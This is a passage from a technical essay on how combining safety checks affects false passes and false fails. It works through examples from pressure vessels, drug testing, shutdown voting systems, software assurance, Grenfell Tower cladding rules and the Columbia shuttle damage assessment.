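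The manufacturer can still release a batch after an unexplained failure. The FDA describes a first result of 89.5 per cent followed by seven retests, all between 98.8 and 99.1 per cent. The investigation finds no laboratory error and no irregularity in production, and other tests on the batch agree with the retests. The quality unit might then conclude that the first result was wrong. This case is very different from one in which only one test passes, because the seven retests differ by at most 0.3 percentage points. Random error of that size could not produce seven such results from a batch that really contained 89.5 per cent.

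The two approaches differ most in how they treat the first failure. Under ACI 318, concrete counts as adequate if its cores are satisfactory, even if nobody has found out why the cylinders were weak. Klinger and colleagues see no point in looking for the cause of a low result if the structure is strong enough, unless there are more low results than expected. The FDA wants an investigation even when the manufacturer rejects the batch, because the same fault may affect other batches. The concrete rule is easier to justify because a core comes from the structure that has to carry the load, which makes it a different and more direct check than a cylinder. A second assay of the same sample only repeats the first check, so passing it is no better evidence than the earlier failure.

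## How a weak check stays hidden, and the case of Grenfell Tower

All these calculations require the false-pass rate of each check, which engineers seldom know. People can use a pass-if-any gate for years without noticing that one check is far laxer than the others.

### Why a weak check goes unnoticed

Most people see only the verdict. The vessel's owner, the insurer and the next inspector may receive a certificate that lists the vessel as fit for service but omits which check it passed. On that certificate, a vessel that passed an hour-long check against a table looks the same as one that a specialist analysed for two weeks.

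The engineer stops at the first pass, so she never runs the computer analysis on a vessel that the table has accepted. Even her complete files would not show how many of those vessels the analysis would have rejected.

Complaints are also a misleading guide to which check is weak. In the earlier example of a thousand components, check 1 alone would reject 294 of the 980 safe ones, and check 3 alone would reject 49. Owners lose money when a check rejects a safe component, so they would have about six times as many reasons to complain about check 1 as about check 3. Yet check 3 lets through ten times as many unsafe components as check 1, and nobody complains about those until one fails.

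Applicants also learn which check is easiest, and manufacturers can design products to pass it. The gate in the example accepts 12.7 per cent of unsafe components. If the makers of all 20 unsafe components redesigned them to pass check 3, the gate would accept all 20, even though the checks had not changed. A laboratory that had measured check 3 on the old designs would still quote a false-pass rate of 10 per cent.

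### Masking

Software testers use the term *masking* when one result prevents another from affecting the decision. In a pass-if-any gate, a single pass masks all the other results, because the component gets through whether they are passes or fails. A single fail masks the other results in a pass-if-all gate, because the component is then rejected regardless of them.

*SWE-219*, a page of NASA's software engineering handbook, requires the project manager to ensure complete *modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC) for safety-critical software. Testers must use every entry and exit point of the code, make each decision come out every possible way, and make each condition in it both true and false. They must also show that each condition can independently change the decision's outcome, which forces them to test conditions whose effects others might hide.

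In one of NASA's examples, a program applies an emergency brake if a sensor reading is above a threshold and an override switch is off. While the switch is on, the brake stays off whatever the sensor reads, so testing in that state can't check the sensor condition. The tester has to turn the switch off and then vary the reading.

The same idea applies to a gate with three checks. The last column of this table lists each check that could reverse the decision if only its result changed.

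| Check 1 | Check 2 | Check 3 | Decision | Could reverse it alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fail | fail | fail | reject | any of the three |
| pass | fail | fail | accept | check 1 |
| fail | pass | fail | accept | check 2 |
| fail | fail | pass | accept | check 3 |
| two or three passes | | | accept | none |

Four cases are enough for MC/DC here, the one where all three checks fail the component and the three where only one check passes it. In the other four combinations, at least two checks pass the component and mask each other.

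The most interesting case is a corroded vessel that passes the table but fails both other methods, because one such vessel proves that the checks are not nested.

MC/DC shows that a condition can affect the outcome of a decision, but not that the condition is correct. Testers could achieve full coverage of the brake program even if its designer had set the threshold far too high. They can also choose any inputs, whereas an evaluator has to find or build a real component that passes one check and fails the rest.

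### Four ways to look for a weak check

The easiest method is to record every sole pass, noting which check accepted the component and whether the others failed it or nobody ran them. In the thousand-component example, the log would show about 686 acceptances by check 1, 236 by check 2 and 58 by check 3. It helps the engineer find the components accepted late, which are more likely to be unsafe. But she cannot tell from the log whether a pass was false or correct. If the first check is too lenient, she sees a long list of quick acceptances, just as she would if it were good.

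Running all the checks on a random sample reveals disagreements that a fallback chain would miss. The engineer might send one in twenty of the vessels that pass the table to the hand calculation and the computer analysis. But the dangerous cases may be too rare for this to work. If 1 in 500 of the vessels that pass the table would fail both other checks, a random sample of 100 will include none of them 82 per cent of the time. She would need to sample about 1,500 vessels for a 95 per cent chance of finding one. Sampling also cannot expose an unsafe vessel that passes all three checks, and a disagreement does not by itself show which check is wrong.

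Once she has complete results for a set of components, she can remove each check in turn and count how many verdicts change. For the thousand components, with independent errors, the averages are:

| Check removed | Safe components newly rejected | Unsafe components newly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Check 1 | 6.9 | 0.18 |
| Check 2 | 11.8 | 0.36 |
| Check 3 | 55.9 | 1.94 |

In practice, the engineer does not know which components are unsafe, so she sees only the totals of about 7, 12 and 58. The high total for check 3 shows how much the gate depends on it, but an excellent check that corrected many false fails could have the same total. The method also fails if two lax checks accept the same components. If the gate had a fourth check identical to check 3, removing either one would change nothing, because the other would still pass the same components. She would have to remove both at once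 to see their effect.

A laboratory can measure the false-pass rate only with components it knows to be unsafe. It might cut a deep groove into the wall of a scrapped vessel, or build a panel from a material that burns easily. It has to run each check separately on each component, since a test of the whole gate would stop at the first pass. Even if none of 30 unsafe components passes a check, the check's false-pass rate could still be as high as 9.5 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. The laboratory also cannot detect a check's weakness to a kind of defect that it left out of its samples.

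### The routes open to a cladding panel

In the early hours of 14 June 2017, a kitchen fire spread to the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, and killed 72 people. According to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024), the fire spread so fast mainly because of the cladding installed in a recent refurbishment. Each panel had a 3 mm core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely, between two 0.5 mm aluminium sheets.

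The Building Regulations require external walls to resist the spread of fire adequately. The government's guidance on how to achieve this, called Approved Document B, offered several ways to show that the outer surface of a tall building was acceptable. By 2002, a surface more than 18 metres above the ground could qualify by any of these routes:

| Route | Added to the guidance | What the applicant had to show |
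|---|---|---|
| National Class 0, by material | 1985 | The product or its surface consists throughout of materials of limited combustibility |
| National Class 0, by test | 1985 | Good enough results in both of two small British tests, BS 476-6 and BS 476-7 |
| Large-scale test | 2000 | Acceptable performance of a complete wall system above a large fire |
| European Class B | 2002 | Good enough results in the single burning item test and the single-flame test |

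This was a pass-if-any gate, although the second route contained a pass-if-all rule. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found the wording of the first route ambiguous. It preferred a reading under which a composite panel could qualify if its surface was of limited combustibility, whatever was behind it.

Class 0 had once been stricter. Under the regulations of 1972 and 1976, a surface material bonded to a backing had to meet the standard together with that backing. The government dropped this condition when it moved the definition into the guidance in 1985. It also replaced "non-combustible" with the weaker "limited combustibility".

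### What each test measured

In BS 476-6, laboratory staff heat the front of a specimen for 20 minutes and measure the temperature of the gases in a chimney above it, which indicates how much heat the product gives off. In BS 476-7, they place a specimen at right angles to a hot panel and measure how far flames spread along its surface. The best rating, Class 1, requires that the flames spread no more than 165 mm in ten minutes.

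A panel with a plastic core can do well in both tests. In BS 476-6, the aluminium can shield the polyethylene from the flame, so that the plastic melts and flows away instead of igniting inside the panel. If the metal stays intact around an enclosed core, nobody can tell from the results that the core is combustible. In BS 476-7, water-cooled plates cover the edges of the specimen, and staff disregard flames from material that has melted and fallen below it.

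Neither result is an error in the test. BS 476-7 is mainly for comparing the exposed surfaces of internal walls and ceilings, and Approved Document B defined Class 0 under the heading "Internal linings". An official who had worked on the guidance could not explain to the Inquiry why the government had chosen this standard for the outside of buildings. Under the four premises for pressure vessels, the check addressed the wrong failure mode.

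The single burning item test is closer to a real fire. Staff mount the product in a corner 1.5 metres high and expose it to a 30 kW gas burner, which represents a burning waste-paper bin. They calculate an index of how quickly the fire grows, which must be below 120 watts per second for Class B, 250 for Class C and 750 for Class D. Class E requires only the small-flame test. If the sponsor chooses to mount the specimen as it would be on a building, the result applies only to that mounting method.

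The large-scale test later became the British Standard BS 8414. Staff build two walls at least 8 metres high, with insulation and fixings, and light a stack of timber at the bottom. The fire peaks at 3 megawatts, a hundred times the output of the gas burner. The wall fails if the temperature 5 metres above the opening rises by more than 600°C for at least 30 seconds within the first 15 minutes.

The small tests also differ in how they treat extra specimens. Under BS 476-6, a laboratory may test up to five specimens and choose three for the result, so it can drop the worst two and benefit from the optimizer's curse. In the single burning item test, a laboratory may also test five specimens instead of the usual three, but it can't benefit in this way because it must discard both the highest and the lowest result.

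### One panel, three results

Well before the fire, the government had evidence on how these routes compared. In 2001 and 2002, the Building Research Establishment (BRE), a former government laboratory, tested 11 cladding products, all sold as Class 0, for the department responsible for building regulations. BRE ran the two British tests on all 11 products, and European and large-scale tests on many of them. This is the method of running all the checks on a sample, although BRE and an industry group chose the products rather than drawing them at random.

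One product was an aluminium panel with a polyethylene core. The Inquiry gives its results:

| Test | Result | By that route |
|---|---|---|
| BS 476-6 and BS 476-7 | Class 0 | pass |
| European tests | Provisional Class D | fail |
| Large-scale test | Over the external temperature limit within 3 minutes and the internal one within 5 | fail |

Five minutes into the large-scale test, the flames were 20 metres high, about twice the height of the test rig. Staff put out the fire and ended the test before six minutes had passed. The panel was a real example of a component that passes one check and fails the others, and the guidance allowed it on a tower.

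A large-scale test covers the whole wall, so its result can't be attributed to the panel alone. But the panel had also done badly in the European tests, and two of BRE's senior scientists told the Inquiry they had concluded that such panels were unsuitable for tall buildings. BRE was much milder in its September 2002 report to the department. It noted that the product had met Class 0 but was among the worst in some of the other tests, and suggested that this might need further consideration. It also called the panel an "aluminium sheet", so readers could not tell from the name that it contained plastic.

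Nobody published the results until after the Inquiry had begun. The Inquiry found no evidence that officials had deliberately ignored a danger they understood, and thought it more likely that they had shelved the results and forgotten them.

BRE's tests also showed that only 4 of the 11 products reached Class 0, the label on which builders relied. Either the manufacturers had misdescribed the other seven, or the same product could pass on one occasion and fail on another. Neither BRE nor the department told the manufacturers or the trading standards authorities about these results.

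An earlier study had compared the routes on more products. To prepare for the European system, the department commissioned the testing company Warringtonfire to find out which European class best matched Class 0. In the report of May 2000, 35 products met Class 0:

| European class | Products that met Class 0 |
|---|---|
| A1 or A2 (better than B) | 10 |
| B | 21 |
| C | 1 |
| D | 2 |
| E | 1 |

The department treated this as good enough agreement to set Class B beside Class 0 in the guidance. It was good enough for the average product, since 31 of the 35 reached Class B or better. The other four matter more when looking for a weak check, because they passed the British route and failed the European one. The report did not identify them, and the department apparently did not try to find out whether they were widely used. The products were chosen after discussions with the industry partners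 that paid for half of the research, so 4 in 35 is not a reliable estimate for the whole market, but it does show that the checks were not nested.

### The panels on the tower

The panels on Grenfell Tower were Reynobond 55 PE, from the French factory of Arconic Architectural Products. Builders can either rivet flat sheets of the material to a frame or hang cassettes on concealed rails. Cassettes, which were used at Grenfell, are sheets that a fabricator has folded into shallow boxes.

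The product's claim to Class 0 began with a test of an earlier panel, Reynobond 160 PE. Warringtonfire's predecessor tested that panel in January 1997, and it met the standard. Arconic began making Reynobond 55 PE in about 2000. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that the newer panel's core and coatings differed from those of the older one, and that Arconic should not have relied on the old results. In 2006, Arconic's UK sales representative warned colleagues that the 1997 certificate did not cover the coated panels they were selling.

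The European results depended on how the panels were fixed. The riveted form had reached Class B, but by early 2005 Arconic had test data in which the cassette form performed too badly to be classified. It kept telling customers that the product was Class B, without distinguishing between the two forms. In December 2014, a French laboratory classified the riveted form as Class C and the cassette form as Class E.

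Buyers saw little of this. In January 2008, the British Board of Agrément (BBA), a commercial body that certifies building products, issued a certificate for Reynobond 55 PE. The certificate stated that the panel "may be regarded as having a Class 0 surface" and did not distinguish between rivets and cassettes. The Inquiry found that Arconic had concealed the cassette results from the BBA, and that the BBA had accepted tests of a different product. The BBA later reissued the certificate without new information, although it had repeatedly asked Arconic for some. In April 2014, Arconic sent the certificate to Harley, the company that installed the cladding, to support using the panels on the tower. Harley passed it on to the main contractor and the architects.

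The BBA had no Class 0 test of this product to rely on, and the cassettes had already failed the European route. But a reader of the certificate would have thought that the panel had passed a known check, and nobody who relied on the certificate needed to ask about the other routes.

### Warnings, and new routes beside the old one

Officials had reason to doubt Class 0 long before they saw the results for the aluminium panel. In 1991, fire spread up the full height of Knowsley Heights, an eleven-storey block near Liverpool with Class 0 plastic cladding. BRE's report on the fire did not mention that the panels could burn. The Inquiry thinks BRE had probably taken "Class 0" to mean "non-combustible", a mistake it repeated in later work.

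In 1994, the BRE scientist Raymond Connolly tested ten complete cladding systems for the department on a 9-metre-high rig. In a system with Class 0 plastic sheets and no barriers in the cavity, the fire climbed the whole rig. He concluded that the small tests did not reflect the danger of a full-scale wall.

A fatal fire at Garnock Court in Scotland followed in 1999. This time, BRE's small tests did show a problem. The plastic panels scored 20.8 on the BS 476-6 index, well above the Class 0 limit of 12, so the cladding should never have qualified. BRE told the local council this but left it out of its report to the department. Class 0 could therefore catch some bad products, which may have made it easier to trust.

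After that fire, a parliamentary committee held an inquiry. It did not think most cladding then in use was a serious threat, but it recommended that all external cladding either be entirely non-combustible or pass a large-scale test. It wanted this standard to replace the existing requirements in the guidance. The department instead kept Class 0 and added the large-scale test as an alternative.

This choice most clearly shows the effect of the pass-if-any rule. Replacing Class 0 with the harder test would have excluded any panel that could not pass that test, but adding it as an alternative excluded nothing, because every product that had been acceptable before still was. The new route helped only makers of products that failed Class 0 but did well in a complete wall. The same happened in 2002, when the department added European Class B. The four products that had fallen short of Class B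 in Warringtonfire's study could still qualify as Class 0.

The minister's reply to the committee in April 2000 shows how a lack of complaints can keep a weak check in place. He wrote that, during a review of the guidance, nobody had suggested that it was insufficient or that following it would lead to unsafe buildings. A stricter standard would have met more opposition. Warringtonfire warned in its report that equating Class 0 with European Class A2 would severely restrict the choice of materials, and one of BRE's scientists accepted that the change could have met resistance from the construction industry.

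In 2002, the department expected to keep the British classes for a transitional period of three years, but it never set an end date, and the period lasted until December 2018. In the meantime, it received many more warnings. By February 2016, it knew that some people in the industry were worried about the routine use of aluminium panels with plain polyethylene cores on tall buildings. After the fire, the government banned these panels on buildings of any height. For the external walls of buildings over 18 metres, it also banned materials below European Class A2 with the best ratings for smoke and burning droplets. That ban sets a single minimum for every material, with no easier national class as an alternative.

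### How much the "or" explains

The wall was not lawful merely because a panel could pass by one route. Approved Document B was guidance, while the law required the wall to adequately resist the spread of fire. The Inquiry found that the walls of Grenfell Tower did not. Two officials responsible for the guidance told the Inquiry they had considered the use of these panels on tall buildings a breach of the regulations, although one of them accepted that the guidance on surfaces allowed them.

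Many builders still treated the guidance as a set of rules. Under the Building Act 1984, a person accused of breaking the regulations can use compliance with an Approved Document as evidence in their defence, so builders had an incentive to follow the text and check nothing more. The guidance had also become less clear about its limits. The 1992 and 2000 editions warned that combustible materials might be dangerous on tall buildings even if the surface met the standard. The 2006 edition kept a general warning about combustible materials but dropped the words about the surface.

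Under the guidance, insulation on a tall building also had to be of limited combustibility, unless the complete wall had passed the large-scale test. The main insulation on Grenfell Tower, Celotex RS5000, was a combustible foam, so a Class 0 surface alone could not bring the whole wall within the guidance.

This table shows the results other rules would have given for the panels themselves. The middle column assumes that the evaluators had accurate test results for the cassettes, and the last column assumes that they had only Arconic's claims.

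| Rule for the surface | With accurate results | With Arconic's claims |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0 only | probably accept | accept |
| Class 0 or European Class B | probably accept | accept |
| European Class B only | reject | accept |
| Both Class 0 and European Class B | reject | accept |
| Large-scale test of the complete wall | probably reject | uncertain |

"Probably" is necessary in the first two rows because the BBA had no valid Class 0 test of this product. The older Reynobond panel and the similar panel in BRE's programme both reached Class 0, so a valid test of this product might well have given the same result.

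The first two rows are identical, so the panels would have been allowed even without the "or". Class 0 was already too weak for this purpose before there were any alternatives to it. But the "or" made two better tests useless as protection, because no manufacturer with a Class 0 product had to take them.

The last column shows how much depended on honesty. Arconic claimed both Class 0 and Class B, so even a rule that required both would have accepted the panels unless someone had checked the claims. Large-scale tests would have been harder to pass with old paperwork, but manufacturers manipulated those too. In May 2014, Celotex passed one with a wall that contained hidden fire-resistant boards, and BRE's report on the test did not mention them. Kingspan, another insulation maker, relied for years on a 2005 test of a product it had since changed.

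The Inquiry blamed dishonest manufacturers, careless certifiers, incompetent contractors and a department that did not act on what it knew. A different rule would not have corrected all of these failures. The department received results in 2002 that showed which check was weak, but it left Class 0 in the guidance for another 16 years.

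## Other ways to combine checks

If the British guidance had required cladding panels to pass both Class 0 and the large-scale fire test, instead of either one, the same tests could have kept dangerous panels off towers. An evaluator can make a gate much stricter or laxer by changing how its checks are combined, without changing the checks themselves.

### Three gates for a thousand components

In the thousand-component example, 20 components are unsafe. The three checks have false-pass rates of 1, 2 and 10 per cent and false-fail rates of 30, 20 and 5 per cent. The table compares three gates that use these checks, assuming that the checks err independently. The two-of-three rule accepts a component if at least two checks pass it.

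| Gate | False-pass rate | False-fail rate | Unsafe components accepted | Safe components rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-if-any | 12.7% | 0.3% | 2.54 | 2.9 |
| Two-of-three | 0.32% | 7.9% | 0.063 | 77.4 |
| Pass-if-all | 0.002% | 46.8% | 0.0004 | 458.6 |

An unsafe component gets through the pass-if-all gate only if all three checks wrongly pass it, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.10. Under the two-of-three rule, two wrong results are enough:

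(0.01 × 0.02 × 0.90) + (0.01 × 0.98 × 0.10) + (0.99 × 0.02 × 0.10) + (0.01 × 0.02 × 0.10) ≈ 0.32 per cent

The two-of-three gate accepts fewer unsafe components and rejects fewer safe ones than check 1 or check 2 alone. Among the three gates, a stricter gate accepts fewer unsafe components but rejects more safe ones, so none is better than another on both kinds of error.

The best choice depends on how much worse a false pass is than a false fail. If one false pass does as much harm as *R* false fails, the expected harm from each gate, counted in false fails, is:

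- pass-if-any: 2.9 + 2.54*R*
- two-of-three: 77.4 + 0.063*R*
- pass-if-all: 458.6 + 0.0004*R*

Of these three, the pass-if-any gate does the least harm if *R* is below about 30, the two-of-three gate if *R* is between about 30 and 6,070, and the pass-if-all gate if *R* is higher. For example, if a needless repair costs $10,000, the pass-if-all gate is the best choice only if accepting an unsafe component costs more than about $61 million on average, including the unsafe components that never fail in service. Both thresholds would be about ten times higher if only 2 of the 1,000 components were unsafe.

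If the checks are nested, the pass-if-any gate has the error rates of check 3, the two-of-three gate those of check 2, and the pass-if-all gate those of check 1. The pass-if-all gate's false-pass rate is then 1 per cent, which is 500 times the rate with independent errors. An engineer who wrongly assumes independence may therefore greatly underestimate the false-pass rate of a pass-if-all gate.

### The price of a strict gate

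A strict gate takes more work. Suppose the three checks take 1, 8 and 80 hours per component, as they do for the corroded vessel. A fallback chain then needs about 9,800 hours for the 1,000 components, and a pass-if-all gate needs about 50,400. The two-of-three gate needs about 38,800 hours if the engineer runs check 3 only when the first two disagree.

For software, gathering the evidence can take more work than building the system. Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, describe a safety-critical system on the RER railway in Paris. It has about 20,000 lines of code, and its safety assurance took 100 person-years.

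Needless repairs cost money and can be dangerous. A welder who repairs a sound vessel may leave a new crack or high residual stresses in it. The pass-if-all gate rejects about 381 more safe components than the two-of-three gate and accepts 0.063 fewer unsafe ones. If more than about 1 in 6,000 needless repairs made a safe component unsafe without anyone noticing, the pass-if-all gate would put more unsafe components into service than the two-of-three gate.

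People are also more likely to bypass a gate that is usually wrong when it rejects something. About 96 per cent of the components that the pass-if-all gate rejects are safe, so a manager who overrules a rejection will rarely cause harm. But if managers overrule one rejection in ten at random, they put 2 of the 20 unsafe components into service. The gate's false-pass rate in practice is then about 10 per cent instead of 0.002 per cent, which is nearly as high as the pass-if-any gate's.

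### Voting in safety shutdown systems

Designers of shutdown systems for chemical plants and other hazardous processes face the same choice between errors. They install several channels, each with its own sensor, and decide how many must signal danger before the plant shuts down. IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, covers several of these voting arrangements.

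These arrangements are named for how many channels it takes to raise the alarm. In a one-of-two system, either channel can shut the plant down, so the system is a pass-if-all gate for continued operation, like the pair of gas detectors described earlier.

A channel can fail without anyone noticing until the next test. Let λ be the rate of such dangerous failures and *T* the time between tests. At time *t* after a test, the probability that a channel has failed is about λ*t* when λ*t* is small. Averaging over the interval gives λ*T*/2 for one channel. A one-of-two system fails to act only if both channels have failed. The probability of this is (λ*t*)² at time *t* and (λ*T*)²/3 on average. The other formulas follow in the same way.

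| Vote | Gate for continued operation | Average probability of failing to act | Result if λ*T* = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | Single check | λ*T*/2 | 0.01 |
| One-of-two | Pass-if-all | (λ*T*)²/3 | 0.00013 |
| Two-of-two | Pass-if-any | λ*T* | 0.02 |
| Two-of-three | Two-of-three | (λ*T*)² | 0.0004 |

These are simplified forms of the formulas in Part 6 of the standard, which also account for repair times and for faults that the system detects by itself.

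A two-of-two system is twice as likely as a single channel to fail to act, because the failure of either channel disables it, but one faulty channel cannot shut the plant down needlessly. A one-of-two system has about twice as many needless shutdowns as a single channel. Two-of-three voting is popular because one faulty channel can neither cause a shutdown nor prevent one.

The formulas assume that the channels fail independently. To correct for this, engineers use the beta factor, β, which is the fraction of a channel's failures that have a common cause and disable the other channels too. A technician might miscalibrate both sensors, for example, or the same dirt might block both pipes. The formula for a one-of-two system then becomes:

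[(1 − β)λ*T*]²/3 + βλ*T*/2

The second term is the failure probability of a single channel multiplied by β. Even a small β makes it the larger part of the total:

| β | Probability of failing to act | Improvement over one channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00013 | 75 times |
| 1% | 0.00023 | 43 times |
| 5% | 0.00062 | 16 times |
| 10% | 0.00111 | 9 times |
| 20% | 0.00209 | 4.8 times |

The improvement can never exceed 1/β, so with a β of 10 per cent, a second channel makes the system at most ten times as reliable, however good each channel is. If β stayed the same, a third channel that could also shut the plant down by itself would lower the probability only from 0.00111 to 0.00100. IEC 61508 sorts safety functions into integrity levels, which affect how engineers may use the system. A probability of 0.00013 is in the range for level 3, while 0.00111 is in the range for level 2, which is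 less demanding.

The same limit applies to a pass-if-all gate. If one in ten false passes at one check comes from an error that a second check shares, adding the second check can reduce false passes by at most a factor of ten.

Common-cause failures are a particular concern with digital equipment, because channels that run the same software contain the same mistakes. Designers can give each channel different software. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argue that nuclear plants should not do this everywhere, because it is expensive and some common-cause failures barely change the frequency of core damage. They recommend first estimating the effect of each failure, using a method they developed at Idaho National Laboratory.

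A single β also gives little information about why channels fail together. Two channels with different software may still rely on the same sensor. *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control* (Shorthill, Chen and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes groups of components that share an input, a functional requirement or a design, and gives each group its own failure probability.

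### Two lines of evidence for one claim

Engineers sometimes support a safety claim with two separate lines of evidence, as in the safety case for the software in the main protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant. In the structure that Bloomfield and Littlewood analyse, the evaluator accepts the claim only if it passes on both lines, so this is a pass-if-all gate. Their paper is a later version of their conference paper *Multi-Legged Arguments* (2003).

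In their main example, the claim is that a protection system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the occasions when the plant needs it. Each line can support this claim, but only if an assumption holds:

- *Testing*: the software handles 4,603 simulated demands without a failure, which gives 99 per cent confidence in the claim. The assumption is that the simulated demands resemble real ones.
- *Proof*: a mathematical proof shows that the program does what its specification requires. The assumption is that the specification correctly describes what the plant needs.

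Suppose the doubt left by the test results is α and the probability that the assumption is false is *p*. If the claim is false whenever the assumption is, the total doubt is at most α(1 − *p*) + *p*. If α and *p* are both 1 per cent, this limit is about 2 per cent. More testing reduces α but not *p*, so after a point the engineer gains more from evidence that relies on a different assumption.

The gain depends mainly on how often both assumptions are false together. Bloomfield and Littlewood calculate it for several cases in which α and *p* are both 10 per cent:

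| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| One line of testing | 81% |
| Two lines of testing, assumptions always false together | 81% |
| Two lines of testing, both assumptions false 5% of the time | 85.5% |
| Two lines of testing, both assumptions false 1% of the time | 89.1% |
| One line of testing and one proof, independent assumptions | 98.1% |

The figures for two lines of testing are based on the cautious assumption that two sound lines justify no more confidence than one. If the claim were certain to be true whenever both lines were sound, and the assumptions were independent, the confidence would be 97.2 per cent. The proof alone gives 90 per cent confidence, and combining it with testing reduces the doubt from 10 per cent to 1.9 per cent.

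Bloomfield and Littlewood doubt that real assumptions are independent. If the engineers misunderstood how operators will use the plant, both the tests and the specification may be wrong. A large and varied group of experts doesn't guarantee independence either. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite a study which found that physicists had been overconfident for more than a century about the accuracy of measured constants, such as the speed of light.

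The two lines of evidence can also contradict each other. If the software fails even once in testing, the claim that it has no faults is false, so the proof no longer counts. The tests might still support the original claim, for example with one failure and 6,635 successful demands. A pass-if-any gate treats each line separately, so it would accept the software on its proof even after the tests had shown the proof was wrong.

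A later model shows how much the gain depends on the evaluator's beliefs. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain quantities and the probabilities that link them. The network includes the software's unknown failure probability, the results of the proof and the tests, and whether the specification and the test oracle are correct. The oracle is the procedure that decides whether the software responded correctly to each test. The model pessimistically assumes that any program passes the proof if the specification is wrong, and that any program passes the tests if the oracle is wrong.

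In one example, the proof and the tests each leave a doubt of 0.12 about the claim, and together they leave 0.045. In another, the proof alone leaves a doubt of 0.12, the tests alone leave 0.074, and together they leave 0.062, so the proof adds very little to the tests.

The larger gain depends on the evaluator's unusual belief that the specification and the oracle are less likely to be wrong together than they would be by chance. This belief follows from the probabilities Littlewood and Wright print, which give a covariance of −0.075 between a correct specification and a correct oracle, although they state it as 0.075. If the two errors were independent and everything else stayed the same, the paper's formula would give a doubt of about 0.07. With an equally strong positive dependence it would give 0.09, so the second line would remove only about a quarter of the doubt.

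Good results can even reduce confidence. In one case, 10,006 tests without a failure raise confidence in the claim from 0.80 to 0.9996, and a successful proof alone raises it to 0.966. With both, confidence is only 0.967, so an evaluator who already has the test results becomes less confident after the proof succeeds. She began with less than a 1 per cent chance that the software was perfect, so a proof that it has no faults raises her doubt about the specification from 0.04 per cent to 3.7 per cent. That doubt lowers her confidence in the claim because, in the model, software with a wrong specification is also more likely to be unreliable.

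Tests alone can have the same effect. In another example, 17,921 tests without a failure lower confidence from 0.996 to 0.668, because they make it more likely that the oracle is missing failures. Littlewood and Wright don't claim that real experts hold such beliefs, and some of their numbers look implausible. Still, the mechanism is familiar from everyday life, as when a smoke alarm stays silent in a smoky kitchen and someone checks the battery.

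### Two predictions for a drug impurity

Drug makers apply a pass-if-all gate to impurities that might cause cancer by damaging DNA. The gate is part of ICH M7, a guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation, which develops common standards with drug regulators. Manufacturing can leave traces of many chemicals in a drug, and testing them all in a laboratory would be slow.

The guideline therefore lets a company start with two computer predictions based on the chemical's structure. One must come from a program that applies rules written by experts, and the other from a statistical model built from earlier test results. If neither prediction gives a reason for concern, the company can treat the chemical as an ordinary impurity without a laboratory test.

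Requiring both predictions to be negative helps only if the programs make different mistakes. Suppose each misses 20 per cent of the chemicals that damage DNA. If their errors are independent, the pair misses 4 per cent, but if the second program also misses half of those the first missed, the pair misses 10 per cent. The guideline asks for complementary methods, but that does not guarantee that their errors are independent, because experts may have written their rules after studying the same chemicals that were used to train the statistical model.

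After a positive prediction, the company can limit the impurity to a very small dose, typically 1.5 micrograms a day for lifelong treatment, or test whether it causes mutations in bacteria. A negative result in a properly conducted bacterial test overrules the prediction. An expert may also review the predictions and give reasons for disagreeing with one.

The procedure is a fallback chain with a pass-if-all gate as its first step. The strict first step limits the number of harmful chemicals that go untested in the laboratory, and the bacterial test keeps most false alarms from causing restrictions. The company can reasonably trust a later pass over an earlier fail, because the bacterial test detects mutations that the programs only predict.

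### A failed check that engineers explained away

The best protection in a fallback chain is to require an explanation for each fail before a later pass can count. The loss of the space shuttle Columbia shows why the explanation has to fit the case. On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and hit the left wing. A team of NASA and contractor engineers had to work out whether the shuttle could return safely.

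According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the engineers used a program called Crater to predict how deeply debris would penetrate the tiles that protect a shuttle from heat. Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tiles were thick, which would have exposed the aluminium airframe to extreme heat during re-entry.

The engineers discounted the prediction because Crater had overestimated the depth of holes in tests with small projectiles, and because it ignored the dense layer at the bottom of each tile, which is much stronger than the rest. They concluded that the foam had probably not gone through the tile.

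Both reasons were true, but the tests behind the first used projectiles no larger than 3 cubic inches. The engineers estimated the foam at 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times that size, and another estimate made during the flight was 640 times that size. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board notes that Crater's precision outside its tested limits was unknown. The engineers therefore had no evidence that Crater would also overestimate the damage from a piece this big. The person who ran Crater had used it only twice before and had doubts about applying it here, but he did not consult the more experienced analysts at another Boeing site.

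The engineers treated the wing's leading edge similarly. It was made of a different material, reinforced carbon-carbon, and they assessed it with a formula based on tests with ice. The formula predicted penetration at impact angles above 15 degrees, and on one possible path the foam would have hit the edge at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, they judged that the edge would survive at 21 degrees and did no further analysis. Managers never received a full account of these assumptions.

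Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. The foam had made a hole in the leading edge, according to the board's summary as published by Spaceflight Now, a news site, so the accident does not prove that Crater was right about the tiles. The proper conclusion was that nobody knew whether the tiles had survived, because Crater had been used so far outside its limits that neither its result nor its record with small projectiles could settle the question.

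The engineers wanted photographs of the wing in orbit, and the board counted three requests for images. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer, warned in an email that without better pictures, the answers might range "from acceptable to not-acceptable to horrible". Managers declined to ask for the pictures. The manager who chaired the mission team was already concerned with the next flight, which NASA would have had to delay if its reasons for flying with foam losses proved unsound.

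To overrule a fail, an engineer should therefore have to identify the assumption that caused it and show, with evidence from comparable cases, that the assumption is wrong for this component. In a well-designed chain this is usually quick. About 314 of the 1,000 components fail check 1, and if most of them fail because the check assumes the weakest permitted steel, an engineer can explain those fails with material certificates. The FDA similarly requires drug manufacturers to investigate a failed test before relying on a retest.

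### More rules for a safer chain

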